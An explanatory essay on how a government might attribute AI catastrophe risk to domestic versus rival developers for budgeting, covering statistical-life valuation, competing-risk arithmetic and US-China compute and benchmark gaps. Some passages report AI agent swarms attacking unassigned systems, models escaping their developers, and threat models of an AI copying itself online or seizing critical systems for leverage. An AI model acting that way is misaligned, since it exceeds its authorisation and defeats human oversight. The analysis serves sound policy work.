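# How much of a country's AI catastrophe risk comes from its own developers, and how much from rivals'

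## Why the origin of AI risk matters to a national budget

An AI catastrophe is an event, caused by artificial intelligence (AI), that kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. Governments can spend money to make one less likely, most obviously at home, where they can fund research, test the models of companies under their jurisdiction and order those companies to take precautions. But a system built in another country can kill the same citizens. To estimate how many of its own people a safety budget will save, a finance ministry therefore has to ask how much of the danger comes from domestic developers and how much from foreign ones.

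Such an event could result from loss of control or misuse. In loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, classes this as a malfunction and treats malicious use as a separate category. In misuse, the system helps a user who intends harm, such as a terrorist who wants to design a pathogen.

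National borders offer little protection in either case. A pathogen travels with its carriers. If people lose control of an AI far cleverer than they are, it could spread copies of itself through the internet as computer viruses do now, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a small precedent at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. That forecast is one executive's judgement, though the incident does show agents reaching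 targets well outside their assigned task.

Countries differ in how carefully their developers build AI systems. According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, whether a model helps to build a weapon depends on its developers' safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A government can influence these choices at its own companies but has much less say over them abroad.

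In late 2026 American companies build the most capable AI systems, followed by Chinese companies. In the testing firm Artificial Analysis's latest ranking, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fill the top ten places (祁, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes twelfth with 47. But China has more companies competing. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China. For an American budget, the United States is the home country, whose government is estimating the risk, and China is the rival, whose developers also put Americans at risk. For a Chinese budget, the roles are reversed.

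### What a life is worth in a budget

Most arguments about AI safety budgets start from the method governments already use to compare deaths with money. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. On average, this would prevent one death, and together they would pay $10 million. That total, called the value of a statistical life, is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death.

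Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe how economists arrive at the $1,000. Some ask people directly. Others look at how much extra workers earn for servicing nuclear reactors, or how much buyers will pay for a bike helmet or a smoke alarm. American agencies rely mainly on wages. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012, so the round figure of $10 million is now a little low.

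Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, uses the standard calculation, in which valuing a life at $10 million makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than the United States produces per person in a year. In most scenarios of Jones's model, spending at least 1 percent of national income a year to reduce AI risk is justified.

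The $100,000 figure comes from taking what people have shown they would pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000 and multiplying it by a hundred. It probably overstates what people would really pay, because a household that would find $1,000 for the small reduction may be unable to find $100,000 for the large one. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a reply to Jones, raises a different doubt, which is that the calculation treats the death of everybody as equal to the total of all the individual deaths, and governments do not seem to act on that. Chevalier tests this with asteroid defense. By a rough estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion to cut the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. That works out at about 4,000 expected lives saved, at some $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark in Chevalier's comparison. The value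 of a statistical life is therefore a guide to what a government should spend if it follows its own rules for road safety, but a poor predictor of what it will spend.

### The case for spending hundreds of billions

Shulman and Thornley apply these rules to the United States government and to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations, have long argued for heavy spending on such risks. Shulman and Thornley argue that the deaths of people alive now are enough to justify this spending, even without concern for future generations.

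They take their main probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord: over a century, 10 percent for AI, 5 percent for nuclear war and 3 percent for engineered pandemics. Together these come to about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk holds steady. An average American would then have roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the worldwide risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

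If a catastrophe would kill 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, cutting the worldwide risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's chance of death by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything now and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount at 7 percent a year, the highest rate that official guidance prescribes. That leaves $646 billion, still above the $400 billion cost. With inputs they consider more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life, a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

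The case for the package depends on the 1 in 1,000 figure, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to picture a huge set of worlds that match the present one as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world per thousand. They call this a low bar. On their cautious values, the package would still break even at about 1 in 1,600, so there is limited room for error.

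The $400 billion covers much more than AI. The itemised costs add up to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion goes to defences against pandemics and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. That $10 billion has to reduce risk by much less to pay for itself. On the same cautious values, cutting the decade's worldwide risk by about 1 in 65,000 is enough.

The $646 billion counts only American lives, and about 80 percent of the life-years saved go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley mention that the same measures protect people elsewhere, and call this an additional reason to fund them. They also note that the US government has counted harm to foreigners before, in its estimate of the damage from carbon emissions. A government that cares only about its own citizens can accept the argument as it stands if its population is large enough. A country with a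 fifth of America's population would get a fifth of the benefit from the same worldwide reduction in risk. If it also valued each life at half the American figure, which Chevalier reports as typical of European estimates, it would get a tenth.

Shulman and Thornley's calculation uses a single worldwide probability of catastrophe and a single reduction in that probability. They warn that competing nations may cut corners in a race, but they never break down the AI risk by the country that creates it.

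Where a threat originates hardly matters for pandemic spending. A network that monitors American wastewater for new pathogens, for example, would detect a foreign germ as readily as a domestic one. But a safety test on an American AI model does nothing directly about a model trained in another country. Suppose the total risk of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent, and a programme removes a tenth of the risk from home developers. If home developers create all of the risk, the total falls by about 0.2 percentage points. If they create half, it falls by about 0.1 points, and the same money saves half as many Americans.

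### Spending money and spending time

Chevalier also considers how other countries would react, which depends on the policy. If the United States and other rich countries pay for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), other countries may benefit without paying. If the United States restrains AI development instead, Chevalier fears that some countries may respond by taking more risk themselves and undo part of the gain, which would be worse than free riding.

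People use the word "safety" for both policies, but they require different sacrifices. Safety spending is money or computing power used to make AI less dangerous, including through testing and research. Pacing means deliberately developing more capable AI more slowly than possible, which sacrifices time as well as money. Amodei makes the same distinction, asking for "not just investing in risk prevention, but pacing the rate of capabilities advancement".

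Safety spending need not slow developers much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. With that added cost, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

Spending on safety research can also slow capability research, because both need the same chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI development, assumes that a laboratory at full speed puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. Under Gan's equations, doubling the safety share to 10 percent makes safety knowledge grow about a fifth faster. If the extra chips come from customer service, the laboratory loses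 revenue but keeps its speed. If they come from capability research, progress slows by about 5 percent, and the safety spending becomes a mild form of pacing. Gan's inputs are illustrative, but any laboratory with a limited supply of chips faces this choice.

Anthropic has taken the bigger step of deliberately slowing down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's second essay in which the company says it delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that Lifland's group at the AI Futures Project estimates the pause postpones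 dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland also thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

If Lifland is right about the timing, a country that slows its AI development alone will lose its lead over rivals before the danger has passed. Slowing down also has opposing effects on the risk from the country's own laboratories. In Gan's model, a slower laboratory reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends more months at each level, and every month with a dangerous system in use carries some risk.

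Safety spending appears in a finance ministry's accounts, but most of what a country gives up by pacing AI development does not. Pacing could cost the treasury almost nothing and still require the country to give up more than safety spending would, because it delays medicines, reduces companies' revenue and shortens the country's lead.

### Domination by a rival

The lead in AI matters to governments partly because a rival that builds far superior AI first might use it to dominate other countries. The value of a statistical life does not capture this danger. Warnings about it date back to at least 2024, when Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argued that authoritarian states could use superintelligence for world conquest. Anthropic has since argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), drawing on an earlier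 essay by Amodei, lists the empowerment of authoritarian governments separately from attacks with millions of casualties.

It makes sense to count a permanent worldwide tyranny separately from a catastrophe, even though it might seem to fit the words "permanently disempowers" in the definition. Such a tyranny requires the rival to succeed, because the rival's leaders can rule through their AI only as long as they control it. After a loss of control, as Rendall and colleagues stress, the AI itself might end up in power. They also count war between the powers as a separate danger. Most citizens of a dominated country might live, so a method that prices only deaths would record almost no loss, a result few governments would accept.

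A government may therefore count both catastrophe and domination as losses, and slowing down can make one less likely and the other more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's delay at home lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of domination by 3. The government gains from the delay only if it considers domination less than two thirds as bad as catastrophe. If it considers domination half as bad, for example, the 3-point increase counts as 1.5 points, which is less than the 2-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

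## What it means for a country to have a share of the risk

Suppose American developers would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody else were building AI, and Chinese developers a 5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, Americans face a total risk of 14.5 percent, not 15, because adding the two double-counts the cases in which both would cause a catastrophe. The American developers' share is 9.75 points if it means the chance that they cause the first catastrophe, and 9.5 points if it means how much the total would fall if they posed no risk. That difference hardly matters, but with risks of 75 and 50 percent the two figures are 58.3 and 37.5 points. A finance ministry that uses the wrong one will badly misjudge how much its spending can reduce the risk.

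### Hazard and probability

The calculation starts from the hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over every month of a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe during that year is slightly lower, about 11 percent, because December's 1 percent applies only if the world has got through to December. The formula is

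$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

where the second term is the chance of getting through the whole period safely. When H is small, P is almost equal to it. As H grows, P falls behind: an H of 1 gives a probability of 63 percent, and an H of 2 gives 86 percent.

When two countries develop AI, the hazards they create add up. *Comparative Review of Modern Competing Risk Methods in High-dimensional Settings* (2025) gives this as the general rule for an event with several possible causes. If home developers create a hazard of 1 percent this month and the rival's developers create 0.5 percent, the world faces a total hazard of 1.5 percent. Cumulative hazards add in the same way.

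The total risk is less than the sum of the countries' standalone risks, where a country's standalone risk is the chance that its developers would cause a catastrophe over the period if no other country's developers posed any danger. In the low-risk example, the standalone risk is 10 percent for the home country and 5 percent for the rival, so the world has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe from the home developers and a 95 percent chance of avoiding one from the rival's. The chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent, which leaves a total risk of 14.5 percent. Adding the standalone risks would give 15 percent, because it would count twice the 0.5 percent chance (10 percent of 5 percent) that both countries' developers would have caused a catastrophe.

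In the high-risk example, the standalone risks are 75 percent at home and 50 percent for the rival. Gan assumes the 75 percent figure for unrestrained development, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The 50 percent was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Adding the two gives an impossible 125 percent. The chance that both countries' development is safe is 0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5 percent, so the total risk is 87.5 percent.

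Both examples assume that neither country's hazard depends on the other's. Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who could die of several diseases. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) points out that this assumption is often unrealistic and can't be tested from the data, because when a patient dies of a heart attack, nobody can observe when the cancer would have killed them. For AI there are also no past catastrophes to study, so anyone who assumes independence for convenience has to defend it case by case.

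### Three ways to divide the total

The incidence share is the part of the total probability in which a given country's developers cause the first catastrophe. Only the first one counts because, as Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, explain, once one such disaster has happened it matters much less which others follow. Gan calculates the home country's incidence over a period of length T as

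$$I_{home} = \int_0^T \lambda_{home}(t)\; e^{-H_{home}(t)-H_{rival}(t)}\, dt$$

λ is the home country's hazard at time t, and the exponential term is the chance that neither country has caused a catastrophe before then. The home country's incidence is the product of these two terms, added up over all months. The rival's incidence has the same form, with the rival's hazard in front of the exponential. The first catastrophe belongs to only one country, so the two incidences add up exactly to the total probability of a catastrophe.

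If the two hazards stay in constant proportion, the integral is unnecessary. If a country always creates two thirds of the total hazard, its incidence is two thirds of the total probability. Koller and colleagues give the same rule for constant hazards.

A country's removal share is how far the total probability of catastrophe would fall if its developers posed no risk. If the hazards are independent, removing the home developers' risk leaves only the rival's standalone risk, so the home country's removal share is the total probability minus the rival's standalone risk.

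The marginal share is how far the total probability of catastrophe falls for one more unit of spending on one country's developers. If the spending cuts that country's cumulative hazard by a small amount, the total probability falls by about that amount times the chance that the world gets through the period safely. That chance is the same whichever country's hazard falls, so the next billion dollars does the most good where it removes the most hazard, which may not be in the country that creates the most.

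Incidence indicates where the first disaster would probably begin, and therefore which laboratories a government's intelligence services should watch and whose officials are likely to see the first signs. The removal share is an upper limit on how much domestic safety work could reduce the risk. The marginal share is the relevant figure for a budget, because a ministry decides how much more to spend and can rarely eliminate a risk entirely.

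Public health statisticians already separate the first two of these questions. The Global Burden of Disease Study, as described in *Global, regional, and national life expectancy, all-cause mortality, and cause-specific mortality*, follows the logic of incidence by assigning each death to the single underlying cause that started the chain of events. The study contrasts this with asking how many deaths would not have occurred without the disease, which is the logic of removal. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, warns that people use one fraction for both purposes, and argues that a removal figure means little unless someone can name an intervention that would eliminate the risk and change nothing else.

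### The two examples worked through

With the hazards in constant proportion, the examples come out as follows, in percentage points.

| | Home, low-risk | Rival, low-risk | Sum | Home, high-risk | Rival, high-risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone risk | 10 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| Incidence share | 9.75 | 4.75 | 14.5 | 58.3 | 29.2 | 87.5 |
| Removal share | 9.5 | 4.5 | 14 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 |

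In the high-risk example, home developers' standalone risk of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and the rival's 50 percent corresponds to half that, 0.69. Home developers therefore create two thirds of the hazard, and their share of the 87.5-point total risk is 58.3 points. Removing their risk would leave the rival's 50 percent, so the total would fall by only 37.5 points. The 20.8-point difference comes from futures in which home developers would cause the first catastrophe and the rival's developers would cause one later in the same period, so a catastrophe would happen even if home developers were perfectly safe.

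In the low-risk example, the cumulative hazards are 0.105 and 0.051, so home developers create about 67 percent of the hazard and account for 9.75 of the 14.5 points of risk. Removing their hazard would save 9.5 points, so the same overlap is a quarter of a point. The two measures are almost interchangeable for someone who thinks the risk is about 10 percent or lower, but not for someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely.

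A country's incidence can also rise when its developers have done nothing differently. Koller and colleagues show this with an imaginary drug trial in which a treatment halves the hazard of the disease under study and leaves the hazard of every other cause of death unchanged. More patients then die of other causes because more of them live long enough to do so. Similarly, suppose a safety programme halves the home hazard in the high-risk example. The home developers' standalone risk falls from 75 to 50 percent, and the total risk falls from 87.5 to 75 percent. Each country's incidence is now 37.5 points. The rival's incidence has risen from 29.2 points, and its share of the total has risen from a third to half, although its developers are as dangerous as before. A minister who saw only the shares might therefore think that the foreign threat had grown.

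Incidence also depends on timing. In the high-risk example, if the home developers' danger ended before the rival's began, the home incidence would be the full 75 points and the rival's only 12.5. If the rival's danger came first, the home incidence would be 37.5 points and the rival's 50. The total is 87.5 points in either order, and the removal shares don't change either. A leading country reaches each level of capability first, so assuming that the two countries' dangers stay in constant proportion may understate its incidence. That assumption would not affect an estimate of how much complete safety at home would reduce the total risk.

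To measure the marginal share, suppose a programme removes a tenth of the home country's hazard. In the low-risk example the total falls by 0.91 points, close to a tenth of the home incidence. In the high-risk example it falls by only 1.9 points, although a tenth of the home incidence is 5.8, because the remaining home hazard or the rival would probably still cause a catastrophe. Removing each further tenth of the original hazard then lowers the total by more than the one before, and the last lowers it by 6.5 points, more than three times as much as the first. The last tenth would presumably also cost far more to remove. Still, a government that believes the risk is very high can expect modest programmes to look poor on this measure and thorough ones to look much better.

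Multiplying the chances of survival also affects where spending does the most good. Elga and colleagues give the case of two independent catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving and one that it has a 40 percent chance of surviving. Raising the 4 percent to 9 is better than raising the 40 percent to 80, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6 percent (9 percent of 40 percent) instead of 3.2 percent (4 percent of 80 percent). So a project's value depends on how much it raises the chance of surviving its own risk, divided by that chance before the project. In the high-risk example, cutting the home country's standalone risk from 75 to 74 percent lowers the total risk by half a point, while cutting the rival's from 50 to 49 percent lowers it by a quarter of a point.

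In their first experiment, Elga and colleagues asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. The participants spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the risks with the worst odds of survival. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of a list of separate projects. Elga concedes in an online discussion of the paper that favouring the worse risk matters little when each risk is below 10 percent. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 99 percent, an equal improvement is worth only 10 percent more on the worse risk. In the low-risk example the difference is under 6 percent, which a ministry could safely ignore.

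Dividing a safety budget in proportion to each source's share of the risk ignores how much the money would reduce that risk. Health research has a similar rule, the fair-share principle, under which a disease that causes 10 percent of all suffering should get 10 percent of the research money. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, objects that the rule leaves out how much good the money would do, because some important questions are beyond present methods and some feasible research is very expensive. The objection applies with more force to AI. If a rival's developers account for a third of the total risk, a ministry cannot usefully spend a third of its budget on them unless it has some way to make them safer.

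Wang also objects that the usual estimates of disease burden count only the immediate causes of illness and leave out the conditions behind them, such as poverty. A country's incidence share has the same defect, because it records whose system caused the catastrophe but not how that system came to exist, which can make a case hard to attribute.

### Cases that are hard to attribute

**A rival's model distilled from a home model.** Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American systems this way since 2024. The NSA,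 one of the three agencies, described the campaigns as industrial-scale in the title of its warning.

If such a model caused a catastrophe, incidence would clearly attribute it to the Chinese developers who trained and ran the model. The American removal share is unclear, because it depends on how the American risk is removed. Koller and colleagues cite an example from medicine, in which ending lung cancer deaths with a new chemotherapy would not affect other causes of death, but ending them by getting people to stop smoking would also prevent heart disease. In the same way, closing the American laboratories would stop Chinese companies from copying American models, but making those models perfectly safe would not.

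The marginal share is clear as long as the ministry credits a programme with all the risk it removes, whichever country's hazard it lowers. For example, money an American company spends on blocking distillation lowers the Chinese hazard. As a rough sense of the possible scale, in Gan's model, if the leader pauses for a year, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader's work cuts the worldwide probability of catastrophe from 29 to 25 percent.

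**Stolen model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the finished model. Suppose a Chinese agency steals an American model's weights, strips out the safeguards and then loses control of it. Incidence then gives no obvious answer, because a rule that counts who built the system assigns the catastrophe to the United States, while a rule that counts who was running it assigns it to China. The medical rule of looking for whatever started the chain of events doesn't settle this, since the chain could start with the training or with the theft.

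The removal shares are no better. Without the American model there would have been nothing to steal, and without the Chinese thieves nobody would have run it unguarded, so each country's removal share includes all of this risk. This matters little for a spending decision. If better security at the American company makes the theft less likely, the return on the security spending is the fall in the total probability of catastrophe, which the ministry can estimate without deciding whom to blame.

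Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced such models. Suppose a group in a third country downloads one, removes its refusals and uses it to design a pathogen. An incidence share based on who built the model clearly assigns the harm to the country of the company that released it. That answer becomes doubtful if the group retrained the model so heavily that it counts as a developer too.

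The removal share can mislead even when it is well defined. If the group could have chosen between an American and a Chinese model of similar ability, removing either one would prevent no deaths, because the group would use the other. Each country then has a removal share of zero for a risk that would not exist if both had kept their weights private. The marginal share depends on when it is measured. Before release, a test that leads the company to withhold a model measurably reduces the risk, provided no equivalent model is available. After release, the company cannot recall the copies, and spending on that model's safeguards does almost nothing to reduce the risk from them.

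If an American company trains a dangerous model in a data centre in another country, both incidence and removal depend on whether "American" refers to the company or to the territory. Either rule gives a clear number, but under the territorial rule the American share of the risk would fall whenever a company moved its chips overseas, even though no American would be any safer. Counting the companies a government can give orders to is more useful for a budget. Under that rule the model is American, because the United States can require the company to test it wherever the chips are.

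The host government also has influence, for example over the site's electricity supply. The two governments might each prevent the same catastrophe, and if both claimed the full reduction in risk, they would count it twice. The marginal share avoids this double counting if each government calculates what its own programme adds to what the other is already doing.

If a rival cuts corners because the home country is racing, and the rival's system causes a catastrophe, incidence clearly assigns all of it to the rival, but that isn't very informative. The removal share fails Levine's test, because the home country can't remove its own risk by ending its race and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose that, in the high-risk example, the rival's standalone risk would drop from 50 to 40 percent if it no longer felt pressure to keep up. Removing the home developers' risk by stopping their race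 would then cut total risk by 47.5 percentage points, while removing it by making their models safe at full speed would still cut total risk by 37.5. If the rival responded to a halt by taking more risks, the halt would cut total risk by less than 37.5 points.

Asking about the marginal share still makes sense, but the answer requires a forecast of the rival's behaviour. Gan's model leaves that out because it fixes the path of the follower's research and safety programme in advance.

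**A disaster arising between two countries' systems.** After the attack on Hugging Face, days passed before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*), even though both companies could discuss the matter openly. Suppose instead that an American AI agent probes a Chinese network, a Chinese defensive system retaliates automatically, and the exchange escalates into a catastrophe that neither system would have caused alone. Incidence could not be calculated in this case, even with perfect records, because its formula requires each catastrophe to belong to one country.

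Removal gives each country a clear figure, but the figures overlap. Levine notes that the fractions of a disease attributable to different risk factors usually add up to more than 100 percent, because a heart attack that needed both high blood pressure and high cholesterol counts in full under each. If the low-risk example also includes a 2 percent risk of a catastrophe that needs both countries' developers, the total rises from 14.5 to 16.2 percent. Removing the home developers' systems then lowers the risk by 11.2 points and removing the rival's lowers it by 6.2, and these add up to 17.4 points, more than the total. In the original example, the removal shares added up to less than the total. The sum therefore depends on whether the countries' developers pose separate risks or contribute to the same one.

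A ministry can keep the arithmetic consistent by listing joint risk separately with its own hazard. The marginal share is again the easiest to apply, because a programme that makes American agents less likely to start such an exchange, or a hotline that lets both governments stop one, lowers the joint hazard by some amount whether or not anyone can attribute that hazard to one country.

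## Where the risk comes from at the end of 2026

Researchers can't observe the monthly hazard that American or Chinese developers create, but they can observe things that should be correlated with it: how much computing power each country has, how capable its models are, how carefully its companies build them, and how often their systems have already gone wrong. The United States is ahead on computing power and capability, so its companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe in the near term. But the leading American companies seem to take more care than the Chinese ones, so the Chinese share of the risk is probably larger than the technology gap alone would suggest.

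### Computing power

Developers need computing power (compute) to train and run AI models. A country with more compute can build more capable systems and run more copies of them, and each copy is another chance for something to go wrong.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China at about 9 to 1. Other estimates are lower. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, or 5 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives 77 and 12 percent, a little over 6 to 1. Epoch AI, which works from customs records and also counts the chips China makes itself, reports in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, or roughly 7 to 1. If China has a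 tenth of the world's compute, a ratio of 9 to 1 would require the United States to have all the rest, so Parrack is probably counting something different.

Smuggling alone could account for a difference of that size. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all Chinese compute. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit.) The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's separate database, *AI Chip Owners*, leaves out smuggled chips. If a 9-to-1 figure also left them out, adding the median estimate would lower the ratio to 6 to 1, and adding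 the top of the range would lower it to about 4 to 1.

Chinese companies have also rented American chips through cloud services. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that researchers know fairly well how many chips China makes and buys, but not how many it rents, because the providers do not publish the figure. A rented chip distorts the ratio twice, because it is added to the American total and left out of the Chinese one, even though a Chinese company is using it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert every chip into H100s by comparing peak calculating speed, a crude measure that does not capture everything that makes a chip useful.

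Forecasts disagree about whether China's AI compute will rise or fall relative to other countries'. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world compute will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031.

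National totals can also mislead because one laboratory with enough chips could cause a catastrophe whatever the rest of the country has. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the important question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place to match the best American laboratory. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, China pools two thirds of its chips, about 10 percent of the world total, in one national project, while the leading American company holds 15 to 20 percent. The American advantage is then 5 to 1 between the countries but only between 1.5 and 2 to 1 between their leading projects.

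Parrack also estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Because researchers cannot split their work perfectly among more machines, Parrack reckons this makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of the compute advantage. Nationally, Parrack estimates that if China put half its compute into research and American laboratories matched that effort, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for running AI systems as China.

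If hazard were proportional to compute, China's developers would create 10 percent of the two countries' combined hazard at a compute ratio of 9 to 1, 20 percent at 4 to 1 and 40 percent at 1.5 to 1, so the Chinese share can vary fourfold depending on what is counted. Compute is a rough guide to hazard, because a company can use it for safety tests as well as for stronger models.

### The gap in months

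In 2026, published estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones have ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months, depending on who measured the gap and how.

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, an American model always held first place. Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

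The US government tests AI models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, using a method from school examinations. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together, which puts all the models on one scale. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. The American model closest to DeepSeek's in score was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

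By DeepSeek's own results, the same model is only about two months behind. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public programming test, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74 percent of tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On a private CAISI test, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A developer can train a model on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, which should be harder to do with a private test. But outsiders cannot check private tests, and CAISI is part of the US government. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, to avoid the suspicion that it had picked ones that favoured American models.

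The gap looked smaller by July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. In general ability, the model matched an American one from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched one from February 2026, a lag of four months.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a ranking of chatbots, at 40 percent lower cost. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that China had caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks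 Moonshot published, but beat Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

The gap was much wider on hacking, which is closer to the skills that could cause a catastrophe. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by the British and American governments in which models tried to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on about 20. The testers call these results preliminary because they could run only a few of their usual tests on Kimi K3.

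| Measurement | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results for the same model | 2 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, Kimi K3 | a couple of weeks |

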